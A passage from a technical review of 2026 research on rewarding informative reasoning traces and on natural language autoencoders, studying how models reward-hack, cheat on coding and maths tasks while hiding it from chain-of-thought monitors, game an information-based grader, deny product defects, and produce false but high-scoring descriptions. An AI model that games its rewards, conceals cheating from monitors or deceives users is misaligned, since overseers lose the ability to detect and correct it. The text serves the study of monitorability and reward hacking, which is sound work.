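This greatly reduced the failures, but explosions still happened occasionally. The researchers added an efficiency reward, which credits a trace for each trace in its group that is both longer and worse at predicting the answer. They also made all other rewards conditional on correct formatting, so garbled output earned nothing. These two changes let runs partly recover from an explosion, though explosions kept recurring in some runs. With all the changes combined, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

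The reward formula may have contributed to the explosions. Because N grows with the length of the trace, a longer trace gets a better score for the same answer probability. A 1,000-token trace that gives each answer token a probability of 0.14 has a reasoning perplexity of 1.28, while a 10-token trace that raises those probabilities to 0.37 has a worse perplexity of 1.35. The ranking favours the longer trace in this case, although the efficiency reward does not. The published comparison tracks output length but doesn't test this part of the reward separately, so the mismatch between the two models may not be the whole cause.

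Long traces can also weaken the training signal. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that probability rewards become nearly indistinguishable as traces lengthen, which makes comparisons within a group unstable and inefficient. Its remedy includes penalizing unnecessarily long traces when the rewards are this similar.

A frozen scoring model is easier to exploit when the explainer also writes the text being scored. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), part of the reward was the likelihood that a frozen reference model gave to the response. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it earned a high likelihood. Scoring a reference answer from a dataset prevents this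 shortcut, because the explainer can't replace that answer with something more predictable.

Updating the scorer has its own risk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies models that give yes-or-no verdicts on their own responses, warns that the reward can rise because the verdicts become more lenient. A scorer that predicts a reference answer can't become lenient in this way, since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, but it can memorise the answers. Tang and colleagues warn that the supervised part of their update rewards predicting the reference answer after any trace, however poor. On short answers, they got the best results by giving this part a weight of 0.01 or less. On proofs, the supervised part needed a weight of about 1, and without it the likelihood of unseen proofs stopped improving at a lower level.

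In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the correct answer is 6, but the model's trace ends with 7 apples. Supervised training at full weight still teaches the model to write "6" after that trace, so the model could learn to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the supervised part by P, which is small when the trace points to another answer. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that earlier log-probability methods did worse because they trained on such mismatches, but they didn't measure the mismatch.

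### When only the final answer counts

Traces can also lose their connection to the answer when an ordinary checker provides the reward. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and calculations with automatic checkers, and tracked two properties of the traces.

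*Causal importance of reasoning*, or CIR, measures whether the model uses its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, force an immediate answer, and record the probability p_k of the answer the model gave after the full trace of T tokens. Then

CIR = average over k of JS( p_k , p_T )

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two probabilities. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 before the trace begins and keeps it throughout, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last step and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37 in nats.

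*Sufficiency of reasoning*, or SR, measures whether someone else could use the trace. The researchers remove the answer from the trace, then ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers agree. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

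During training with the checker, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before writing the trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix task, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

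Yu and colleagues tested whether such traces served any purpose by training separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure was high, writing a trace raised accuracy by 18 points. So a checker can leave in place a trace that doesn't improve the answer, because the trace reduces the model's reward little or not at all. Such a trace is arguably worse for someone reading it as an explanation than the near-empty traces in the log-probability experiments, because it still looks like reasoning.

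A small warm start fixed much of the problem. For eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero, the researchers collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained Qwen on the reasoning but not the final answers. They then ran the same training with the checker.

| Worked solutions | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
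| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, is to add either CIR or SR to the checker's reward. Yu and colleagues found that this raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Adding CIR closely resembles training on a likelihood gain, because it rewards a trace for changing the probability of the answer. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers repeated the test after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. CIR can also rise without any improvement in the finished trace if the model becomes worse at answering early. The most convincing result is therefore that training on CIR generally raised SR as well, because the traces became easier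 to use for GPT-4o mini, which played no part in the CIR reward.

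## Reasoning traces rewarded for informing about the model's own output

A trace can also earn its reward by making the model's own output predictable. In the score that Anwar and colleagues use, with 16 traces for each prompt x, the trace z_i that led to output o_i earns

reward = log q(o_i | x, z_i) − log [ ( q(o_i | x, z_1) + … + q(o_i | x, z_16) ) / 16 ]

where q is the model's own probability. A trace scores well when its output is likely after it and unlikely after the other traces. The training program has to score every output after every trace, which makes 256 combinations per prompt.

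### What copying the answer earns

The obvious way to make an output predictable is to state it in the trace. The contrast with other traces reduces the reward for doing this, as a multiple-choice question shows.

| The group of 16 traces | Output's probability after its own trace | Average after all 16 | Reward in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state "C" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half state "C", half state "D" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
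| Half favour C at 0.8, half favour D at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| One states "C", the others favour C at 0.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

A plain log-probability reward would give every trace in the first row the maximum, but this reward gives them nothing because they all predict the output equally well. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a model can raise this reward only if its outputs differ from sample to sample and each output is predictable from its own trace.

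That is true of the average reward, but reinforcement learning compares the traces within a group. Suppose all 16 outputs in the last row are C. The 15 traces that don't copy then score −0.02, and the one that copies scores 0.22 nats higher. The gap would be the same under a plain log-probability reward, because the baseline cancels among traces with the same output. The contrast therefore leaves an incentive to start copying, although it removes the reward for copying once every trace does it.

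A cap on the reward limits this incentive. The program divides the reward by the output's length, multiplies it by a constant and cuts it off at a maximum. In the coding experiment, the bonus reached its maximum of 0.5 at 0.025 nats per token, while passing the tests earned 1. The cap needed tuning because a 3-billion-parameter model kept cheating under a low cap, and under a high one it produced very simple traces and degenerate outputs that often failed even as cheats.

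### Three tasks with a loophole

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on tasks on which a model could cheat. In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the model saw two of the three tests and earned the task reward for passing them. It could cheat by hardcoding the two expected results, which the hidden test would detect. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, the checker accepted either the right answer or any negative number, and the prompt included a hint that negative answers earned a high reward. In Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and earned the reward if the translation compiled. A statement with no content also compiles, so a separate language model judged whether the translations were faithful.

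The models in the main experiments were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor, also a Qwen2.5-7B model, read the prompt and the trace but not the output. Some runs added a reward for traces that the monitor didn't flag, which encourages a cheating model to hide its cheating. Others added both this reward and the information reward. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. Its final column shows the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, calculated from the cheating rate.

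| Task | Reward | Cheating | Truly correct | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if it never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| BigMath | Task | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
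| BigMath | Task + monitor + information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean4 | Task | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor + information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.3% |

The information reward cut cheating sharply on all three tasks. On MBPP and BigMath, it reduced cheating almost as much as a method that needs labels, which rewards a trace when the monitor reaches the correct verdict from it. That method reduced cheating to 5.5% on MBPP, 0.7% on BigMath and 6.3% on Lean4. Results were similar on Lean4 for Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, which cheated 18% of the time with the information reward and 83% with the task reward alone.

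The information reward does not itself penalise cheating, since a trace that states a hardcoded answer predicts the output very well. The improvement probably comes from combining it with the monitor reward. Open cheating loses the monitor reward and concealed cheating loses the information reward, but an honest solution with an honest trace can receive both in full.

The gains in monitor accuracy are harder to credit to better traces, because a monitor can be right most of the time without detecting anything when a model rarely cheats. With the information reward, the monitor was barely more accurate on MBPP than one that never flags cheating, and it was less accurate than that on BigMath and Lean4. These figures therefore show that the models cheated less, but not that their traces revealed the remaining cheating. The high accuracy on MBPP under the task reward alone is better evidence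 of informative traces, because nearly all the outputs were cheats and the monitor caught most of them.

On BigMath, the information estimates averaged −0.116 under the task reward and 0.069 with the information reward, but this rise isn't a clean measurement of how much information the traces gained. True mutual information is never negative. The average could have fallen below zero because the model sampled its outputs at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, or because dividing by length gives short outputs extra weight.

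### Traces that lose information without any pressure to hide

On BigMath and Lean4, monitor accuracy fell sharply when the models were trained on the task reward alone, even though they weren't rewarded for fooling the monitor. The models wrote reasoning traces that read like genuine attempts, then gave outputs that used the loophole.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found the same problem on other tasks. They rewarded three models for breaking their instructions, for example by exceeding a word limit, and the reward did not depend on the traces. On average across models and tasks, 87% of responses cheated, but a monitor flagged only 18% of those. On the word-limit task, the traces mostly discussed staying within the limit, while outputs could be three times too long. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons about the instructions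 in its prompt but still learns whatever earns the reward. When they added a description of the actual reward to the training prompts, the traces began to mention it, and the study's two measures of monitorability rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points.

This supports rewarding informative traces, because traces don't reliably stay informative when left alone. But it doesn't show which information the reward will add. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Be Monitored* that some of it may have nothing to do with the property being monitored. Lean4 is a plausible example. The information estimate ended three times as high with the information reward as with the task reward alone, but the monitor remained poor. During those runs, the monitor's accuracy tended to fall as the estimate rose, with a rank correlation of −0.42.

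Anwar and colleagues also used a language model to grade traces from 0 to 4 on *coverage*, which is how completely a trace contains the reasoning behind the output.

| Task | Task reward | Task + monitor | Task + monitor + information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| BigMath | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Lean4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

Legibility, graded on the same scale, stayed close to 4 throughout, so the traces didn't become garbled. Coverage rose most clearly on MBPP and Lean4. On BigMath, nearly all of the increase came with the monitor reward, in runs where the model cheated in 97% of outputs and the monitor was right 6% of the time. A trace can evidently get a high grade for completeness without showing that the final answer isn't based on it.

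Some of the new content was the output itself. On Lean4, 53% of traces contained the complete final translation, compared with none from models trained on the true reward. The researchers attribute these copies to the model drafting its translation in the trace. A typical copied passage began 58% of the way through the trace and ended at 78%, and the model corrected itself in 4.8% of traces, up from 0.5% under the true reward. On BigMath, traces often state the answer whatever the reward, because a derivation normally ends with it.

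Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points on every task, so copying doesn't explain the monitoring results. But the researchers didn't recompute the information estimate after the deletion, so it's unclear how much of the estimate's rise came from copying. The Lean4 drafts are evidence against the researchers' conjecture that copying isn't a stable solution.

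### Telling the model how the grader works

Small models may fail to exploit the reward because they don't know what it measures. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used three prompts. The standard prompt had no information about the reward. In the "predictability" prompt, they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In the "estimator" prompt, they described the estimator and explained how to exploit it.

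They counted how often each trace copied the answer. They also used a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to look for *explicit gaming*, meaning traces in which the trained model intentionally tried to exploit the grader. Control runs under two of the prompts used the task reward instead.

| Reward | Prompt | Information estimate | Mean answer copies | Traces with at least two copies | Explicit gaming | Coverage | Task accuracy |
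|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Standard | 0.0509 | 0.50 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.81 | 81.6% |
| Information | Predictability | 0.0642 | 2.46 | 55.1% | 0.9% | 3.52 | 91.3% |
| Information | Estimator | 0.0578 | 1.06 | 26.0% | 1.1% | 3.81 | 90.0% |
| Task | Standard | 0.0389 | 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.82 | 91.4% |
| Task | Estimator | 0.0414 | 0.33 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.85 | 89.8% |

Anwar and colleagues take these results to mean that gaming is possible but that current models don't seem to do it. Explicit gaming stayed near 1%, and they judged that the information estimate didn't differ meaningfully between prompts. They also checked whether the model had artificially varied its outputs, which would raise the contrast between traces, but the similarity of outputs across samples hardly changed.

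The figures are less reassuring than that. The estimate rose by 26% under the predictability prompt and by 14% under the estimator prompt, and copying also rose more under the predictability prompt. Under the standard prompt, the model trained on the information reward scored 0.0120 higher than the one trained on the task reward. The predictability prompt added another 0.0133, so describing the goal raised the estimate by more than training on the information reward instead of the task reward did.

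Under the estimator prompt, 26.0% of traces contained at least two copies with the information reward, but only 2.0% did in the control run with the task reward. The prompt's description of the grader was therefore not enough to produce the copying, and the reward mattered too. The researchers didn't run a task-reward control for the predictability prompt, so it is unclear how much of the largest increase came from the prompt's wording alone. They also report one figure per condition without error bars, which makes the smaller differences uncertain.

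Explicit gaming is a narrow measure because it depends on the model revealing its intention. In one trace, the model wrote that the answer matched directly and added, "That yields high MI." If a model had merely learned to repeat its answers, its traces would contain no such statement for the judge to find. The within-group incentive predicts this repetition because a trace that repeats the answer is rewarded as long as some other traces in the group leave the answer less certain.

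The harm was mild, since reading the same answer twice doesn't mislead anyone and legibility stayed above 3.9. But the model did game the measure. Its score rose while coverage stayed the same under the estimator prompt and fell under the predictability prompt.

### Repairing traces after other training has damaged them

In the experiments on cheating, the information reward competed with rewards for the task and for passing the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the information reward in a separate training stage, with no task reward and no monitor.

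The new version focuses on the least informative traces by capping rewards at the 75th percentile of each group. A trace already above the cap gains nothing by becoming more informative. In tests with GPT-OSS-120B, both the average and the worst traces got better grades in every comparison than they did with training on the plain average, although some differences were tiny.

The other change limits how far training can alter what a trace means. Training could make a familiar trace more informative by attaching a new output to it. To discourage this, the program compares the outputs that follow the same prompt and trace before and after training, using the χ² divergence:

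χ² = sum over outputs o of [ q_new(o | x, z) − q_old(o | x, z) ]² / q_old(o | x, z)

If all that matters is whether the code cheats, and cheating follows a given trace with probability p before training and p′ after it, the divergence is (p′ − p)² / [p(1 − p)]. Suppose a trace that describes honest code leads to a cheat 10% of the time. Raising this to 90% gives a divergence of 7.1, while a budget of 0.4 would allow a rise only to 29%. The budget applies to an average, so single traces can exceed it. A controller increases the penalty's weight whenever the measured divergence exceeds the budget.

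An ordinary KL penalty on the whole text would also discourage new traces. The χ² limit lets the model write different traces, as long as each still leads to roughly the outputs it led to before. The program applies the information reward only to the words of the trace and the penalty only to the words of the output.

To test the method, the researchers started from a Qwen2.5-7B model that usually cheated on MBPP and concealed it. They trained it with and without the limit, then had each version attempt 192 new tasks four times each.

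| Model | Cheating | Truly correct | Cheats flagged (recall) | False alarms on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit because it solves more tasks and triggers fewer false alarms. Across all runs combined, 77% of flags were correct with the limit, compared with 23% without it. But the limit also left more cheats undetected, about 17 per 100 outputs compared with 5, so a developer who mainly fears missed cheating might prefer the version without it.

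The version without the limit cheated less partly because more than two thirds of its outputs neither solved the task nor cheated, compared with about a quarter when the limit applied. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 12 percentage points on the share of correct solutions.

The result with the limit depends on the size of the budget. The researchers chose 0.4 from measurements made during training, before they looked at the new tasks. With a budget of 0.5, correct solutions fell to 30.4% and false alarms rose to 14.9%. With a budget of 1.0, the figures were 38.5% and 11.8%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and one run at 0.5 collapsed, so the results don't establish that 0.4 is special, but they show that developers can't yet predict the trade-off a given budget will produce.

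### Revelation and replacement

Concealed cheating can become more predictable in two ways, both of which improve monitoring. In *revelation*, the model still cheats but discloses this in its trace. In *replacement*, the model changes its behaviour by moving to a different combination of trace and output, such as honest reasoning followed by honest code.

The information reward is the same for accurate traces and consistently reversed ones. Suppose half of a model's outputs cheat, and each trace describes either cheating or an honest solution. If the traces match the outputs, they contain one bit of information about cheating. They also contain one bit if every trace describes the opposite of what the model does, because a reader who knows the pattern can reverse it. If every output cheats, even an accurate trace contains no information about whether the model cheated, because that is already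 certain, but it can still help predict the exact code.

Which route training takes depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes reasons honestly and writes correct code, training can make that combination more common. If it never does, replacement can't begin until the model first produces that combination during training. Revelation likewise requires the model to sometimes cheat and describe the cheat in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suspect that their MBPP model could still solve tasks honestly but had become unlikely to describe a cheat, because its earlier training had punished such descriptions.

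They tested this by letting one model write the trace and another write the code.

| Who wrote the trace | Who wrote the code | Correct, repair with the limit | Correct, repair without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Original model | Repaired model | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Repaired model | Original model | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Repaired model | Repaired model | 48.2% | 22.4% |

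With the limit in place, when the original model started from the repaired model's traces, it wrote correct code almost as often as the repaired model did. The repaired model did no better than the original when it had to continue the original's traces. This is good evidence of replacement, because nearly all of the gain came from writing different traces, and such traces already had this effect on the code before the repair.

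The researchers introduced the limit to stop training from changing which output follows a trace, but the same test gives less support to this reason. Even without the limit, switching from the original model to the repaired one after a fixed trace lowered the share of correct code by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.3. Most of the gap between the two versions came from the traces themselves. The limit helped, but this experiment doesn't show that it did so by preserving the traces' meaning.

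The monitor may have caught more of the remaining cheats, 37.4% instead of 1.4%, because the traces revealed more or because the cheats that survived were easier to spot. An experiment with a customer-support model, GPT-OSS-120B, addresses the second possibility. Earlier training on synthetic documents had taught the model to deny known product defects and to obscure this in its traces. After repair with the limit, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%. Among scenarios that produced deception both before and after the repair, detection rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the improvement didn't come only from a change in which scenarios remained.

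Here the version without the limit did better, making no denials and disclosing every defect. The limit keeps the model's responses after a given trace close to its earlier ones, including the dishonest ones, so it protects good behavior but can slow the correction of bad behavior.

### Shortened traces and undamaged models

Training that rewards brevity can also remove information that monitors need. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning, which cut the median trace on GPQA's hardest questions from 881 tokens to 261. A combined grade for coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The information reward, with a budget of 1, raised the grade to 3.66 while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME, a mathematics competition that wasn't part of the training, the reward recovered only 24% of the lost grade. Task accuracy didn't fall, and on AIME it rose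 from 58.8% to 64.2%.

The most useful result for judging the information reward comes from a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of harmful requests, and two monitors predicted from partial traces whether the response would be unsafe. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights accuracy on safe and unsafe responses equally, so a monitor can't score well by always predicting the more common kind.

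| Requests | GPT-4.1-nano as monitor | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

Neither monitor was used in training, and the reward used no safety labels. On SORRY-Bench the share of unsafe responses barely changed, so better behaviour can't explain the gain there. This is much stronger evidence than the plain accuracy figures from the cheating experiments that the traces became more informative to other readers.

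Gains in information can come with much longer traces. On a set of ethical dilemmas, 50 steps of the same training lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's traces from 33 sentences to 61. The researchers checked which stretches of reasoning noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. The share of traces with at least one such stretch rose from 15% to 18%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the share of all stretches that had this effect fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. By step 100 the traces averaged 109 sentences, and the researchers chose to report the 50-step run after seeing this growth.

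## Can the score rise while the statements are false?

A monitor can compare a reasoning trace with the output that follows it. Checking a description of an activation is harder, because the activation is just a list of numbers. But descriptions from natural language autoencoders also make claims about the text the model was reading, and anyone can check those claims against the text. This makes these autoencoders a good test of whether statements become more accurate as the score rises.

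### The two halves and their training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their explainer the activation verbalizer. It describes an activation in four or five snippets of text. Their scorer, the activation reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description.

In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets cut off at a random point. It was instructed to name the features a language model would use to predict what came next, as if describing that model's thoughts. Both halves therefore first learned from Claude's guesses, which it made from the snippets without access to the activations.

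Joint training on the explainer's own descriptions then raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. No step in this process checks whether a description is true, because the measure compares vectors rather than claims, as Šekrst and Geld note.

### What improved

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also became more informative, using five evaluations built around facts that the activations should encode, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Scores on all five rose during training for each of three Claude models, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. It explained the least variance of the three but scored best on four of the five evaluations. A model that could read the original text would do well on all of these tests, so they don't show that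 the descriptions reveal anything the text doesn't.

An auditing task comes closer to showing this. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent then had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws.

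Without seeing any training data, agents with the autoencoder did this in roughly 12–15% of runs, several times as often as agents without it. But the explainer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the synthetic documents. Agents that could search those documents directly often found the answer almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

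The steering tests, which changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, also suggest that the descriptions contain real information. But the success rate alone doesn't show the tests' limits. Adding the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions changed the rhyme, but replacing the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

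The description in the rhyme experiment was also partly false. It mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header and quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Its claim about the planned rhyme was still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and checking any important finding with another method. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

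### What stayed flat and what got worse

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the source text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, accuracy depended on how specific the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Share that the text supported |
|---|---|---|
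| Theme | The text concerns the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were on topic. For example, one description named a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, but the text was about Korean historical records in general and didn't mention that chronicle. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

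Writing quality declined steadily, which the researchers don't find surprising because nothing rewarded good writing. The logarithm they applied to the reconstruction error may also have contributed. In informal experiments without it, training was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same variance explained. A private code is an unlikely cause, since paraphrasing the descriptions made reconstruction only slightly worse.

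They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error changed. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right topic raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims didn't fall with more training, although the trends suggest that training should favour true claims, and the researchers say one might have expected more training to reduce the false ones.

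### How a false detail can raise the score

The deletion test shows that some false claims help the scorer. *Cycle-consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026), which independently developed a similar method, gives an example of a partly false description. The source text was a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects were wrong, but a female character was indeed giving counted objects to someone. In a test with 1,000 activations, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the correct activation 95.7% of the time. Chalnev treats this mostly as confirmation that the reconstruction works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

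A false detail can even score better than a true but vaguer statement. Suppose an activation shows that the text is about one of ten equally likely Joseon kings, with a faint hint as to which one. Represent each king by a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. If the scorer rebuilds the average of the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, its expected squared error is

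error = 1 − (p₁² + … + p₁₀²)

The description "a Joseon king" leaves each king's probability at 0.1, for an error of 0.90. If the explainer instead always names the most likely king and is right 24% of the time, a scorer trained on many such guesses gives the named king a probability of 0.24 and each of the others about 0.084, which lowers the average error to 0.88. Naming a king therefore scores better than the vague description, even though the name is wrong about three times in four and the vague description is always true. The scorer's probabilities account for how often the name is wrong, but a person reading the description may simply believe it.

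*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about Qwen 3.6-27B, tests how much the score depends on the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions. A judge model rated about 90% of these details as unsupported by the source text. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the variance explained by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the details lowered it by 0.072. The post concludes that the false details carry most of the information.

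That conclusion may go too far, because the replaced specifics included quotations, and descriptions often quote the last word of the source correctly. In an experiment on Gemma 3 12B, *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that deleting the paragraph about this last word raised the reconstruction error much more than deleting the other two paragraphs did. Replacing a few correct quotations could therefore account for much of the damage in the replacement test.

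Falsifying one claim in a description affects the reconstruction much less than substituting a description of another conversation. Denamganaï tested this by having another model falsify one claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original description led to a better reconstruction than the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points. It led to a better reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. On average, the false claim increased the angle between the reconstructed and true activations by 0.06 degrees, while using another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees.

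The experiment assumes that the explainer's original description is true, which is doubtful given how many of the explainer's specific claims are false. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would move the result closer to chance. But the tiny change in angle doesn't depend on this assumption, and it shows that one word can change what a person would believe about the conversation while barely affecting the score.

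### Starting from false descriptions

If training favoured true claims strongly enough, an explainer that started by making false claims should learn to stop. Zhang and Turner tested this in a 2026 study that Denamganaï discusses. They used Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents to train autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the texts Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest variant, Zhang and Turner appended the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start text. The explainer learned to repeat it, but joint training removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 iterations. They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200.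 They attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since words about Carthage took up space that more useful words could fill.

In the harsher variant, Claude identified the important features of a text and then wrote something false but related to them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later split the trained explainer's descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1. The researchers call an accurate claim "plausible" instead of "true" because a claim can be right about the text without describing what the model computed.

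| Warm-start texts | Variance explained from Claude's texts | Variance explained after joint training | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start lowered the final score by only 0.02, although 99.3% of the explainer's claims were still implausible. Joint training had eliminated the remarks about Carthage, which didn't help reconstruction, but it left false text that did. The run with ordinary guesses is more worrying for normal use, because its score improved while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

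Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for why the false descriptions score high. One is that a few true fragments are enough. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary texts reached 0.67 after 540 iterations, so the description of the final word can account for most of the score by itself.

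The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. Claude's inventions depend on the text it has just read, so a scorer could learn which inventions tend to go with which texts. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers the other model generated. The first explanation has more direct evidence, but both could be true. Deleting the final paragraph from the false-start descriptions would show how much the rest contributes.

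In a quick follow-up, the warm start trained the explainer to quote the last 64 tokens of the source. The explainer was bad at this, and after joint training it wrote loose imitations of the source instead. In one source passage, a web development company warned a public television network that another web development company was scamming it. The explainer turned this into a story about a client's search for a new web developer. The explainer trained this way also reached a score of 0.67. Ordinary guesses, false statements and imitations had led to nearly the same score, so a reader can tell little from the score about which kind of text they are getting.

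These experiments used a small, fairly old model and a small dataset, so the rates may not apply to larger models. Even the better of the two Qwen explainers was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and Turner point out that the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61), but activations from different models may not be equally easy to rebuild. The comparison between the two Qwen runs is stronger evidence, because both rebuilt activations from the same model.

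### What longer training adds and removes

Training can also make a description less useful without making it less true, by replacing what an auditor needs with something else. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several abilities over 500 iterations of joint training on Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over 12 runs, three random seeds for each of four versions of the method.

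Some of their tests require information that the model has but can't easily report. For example, Qwen3-8B had to name the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age group of a blogger. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can make information more usable, even though they contain many false claims.

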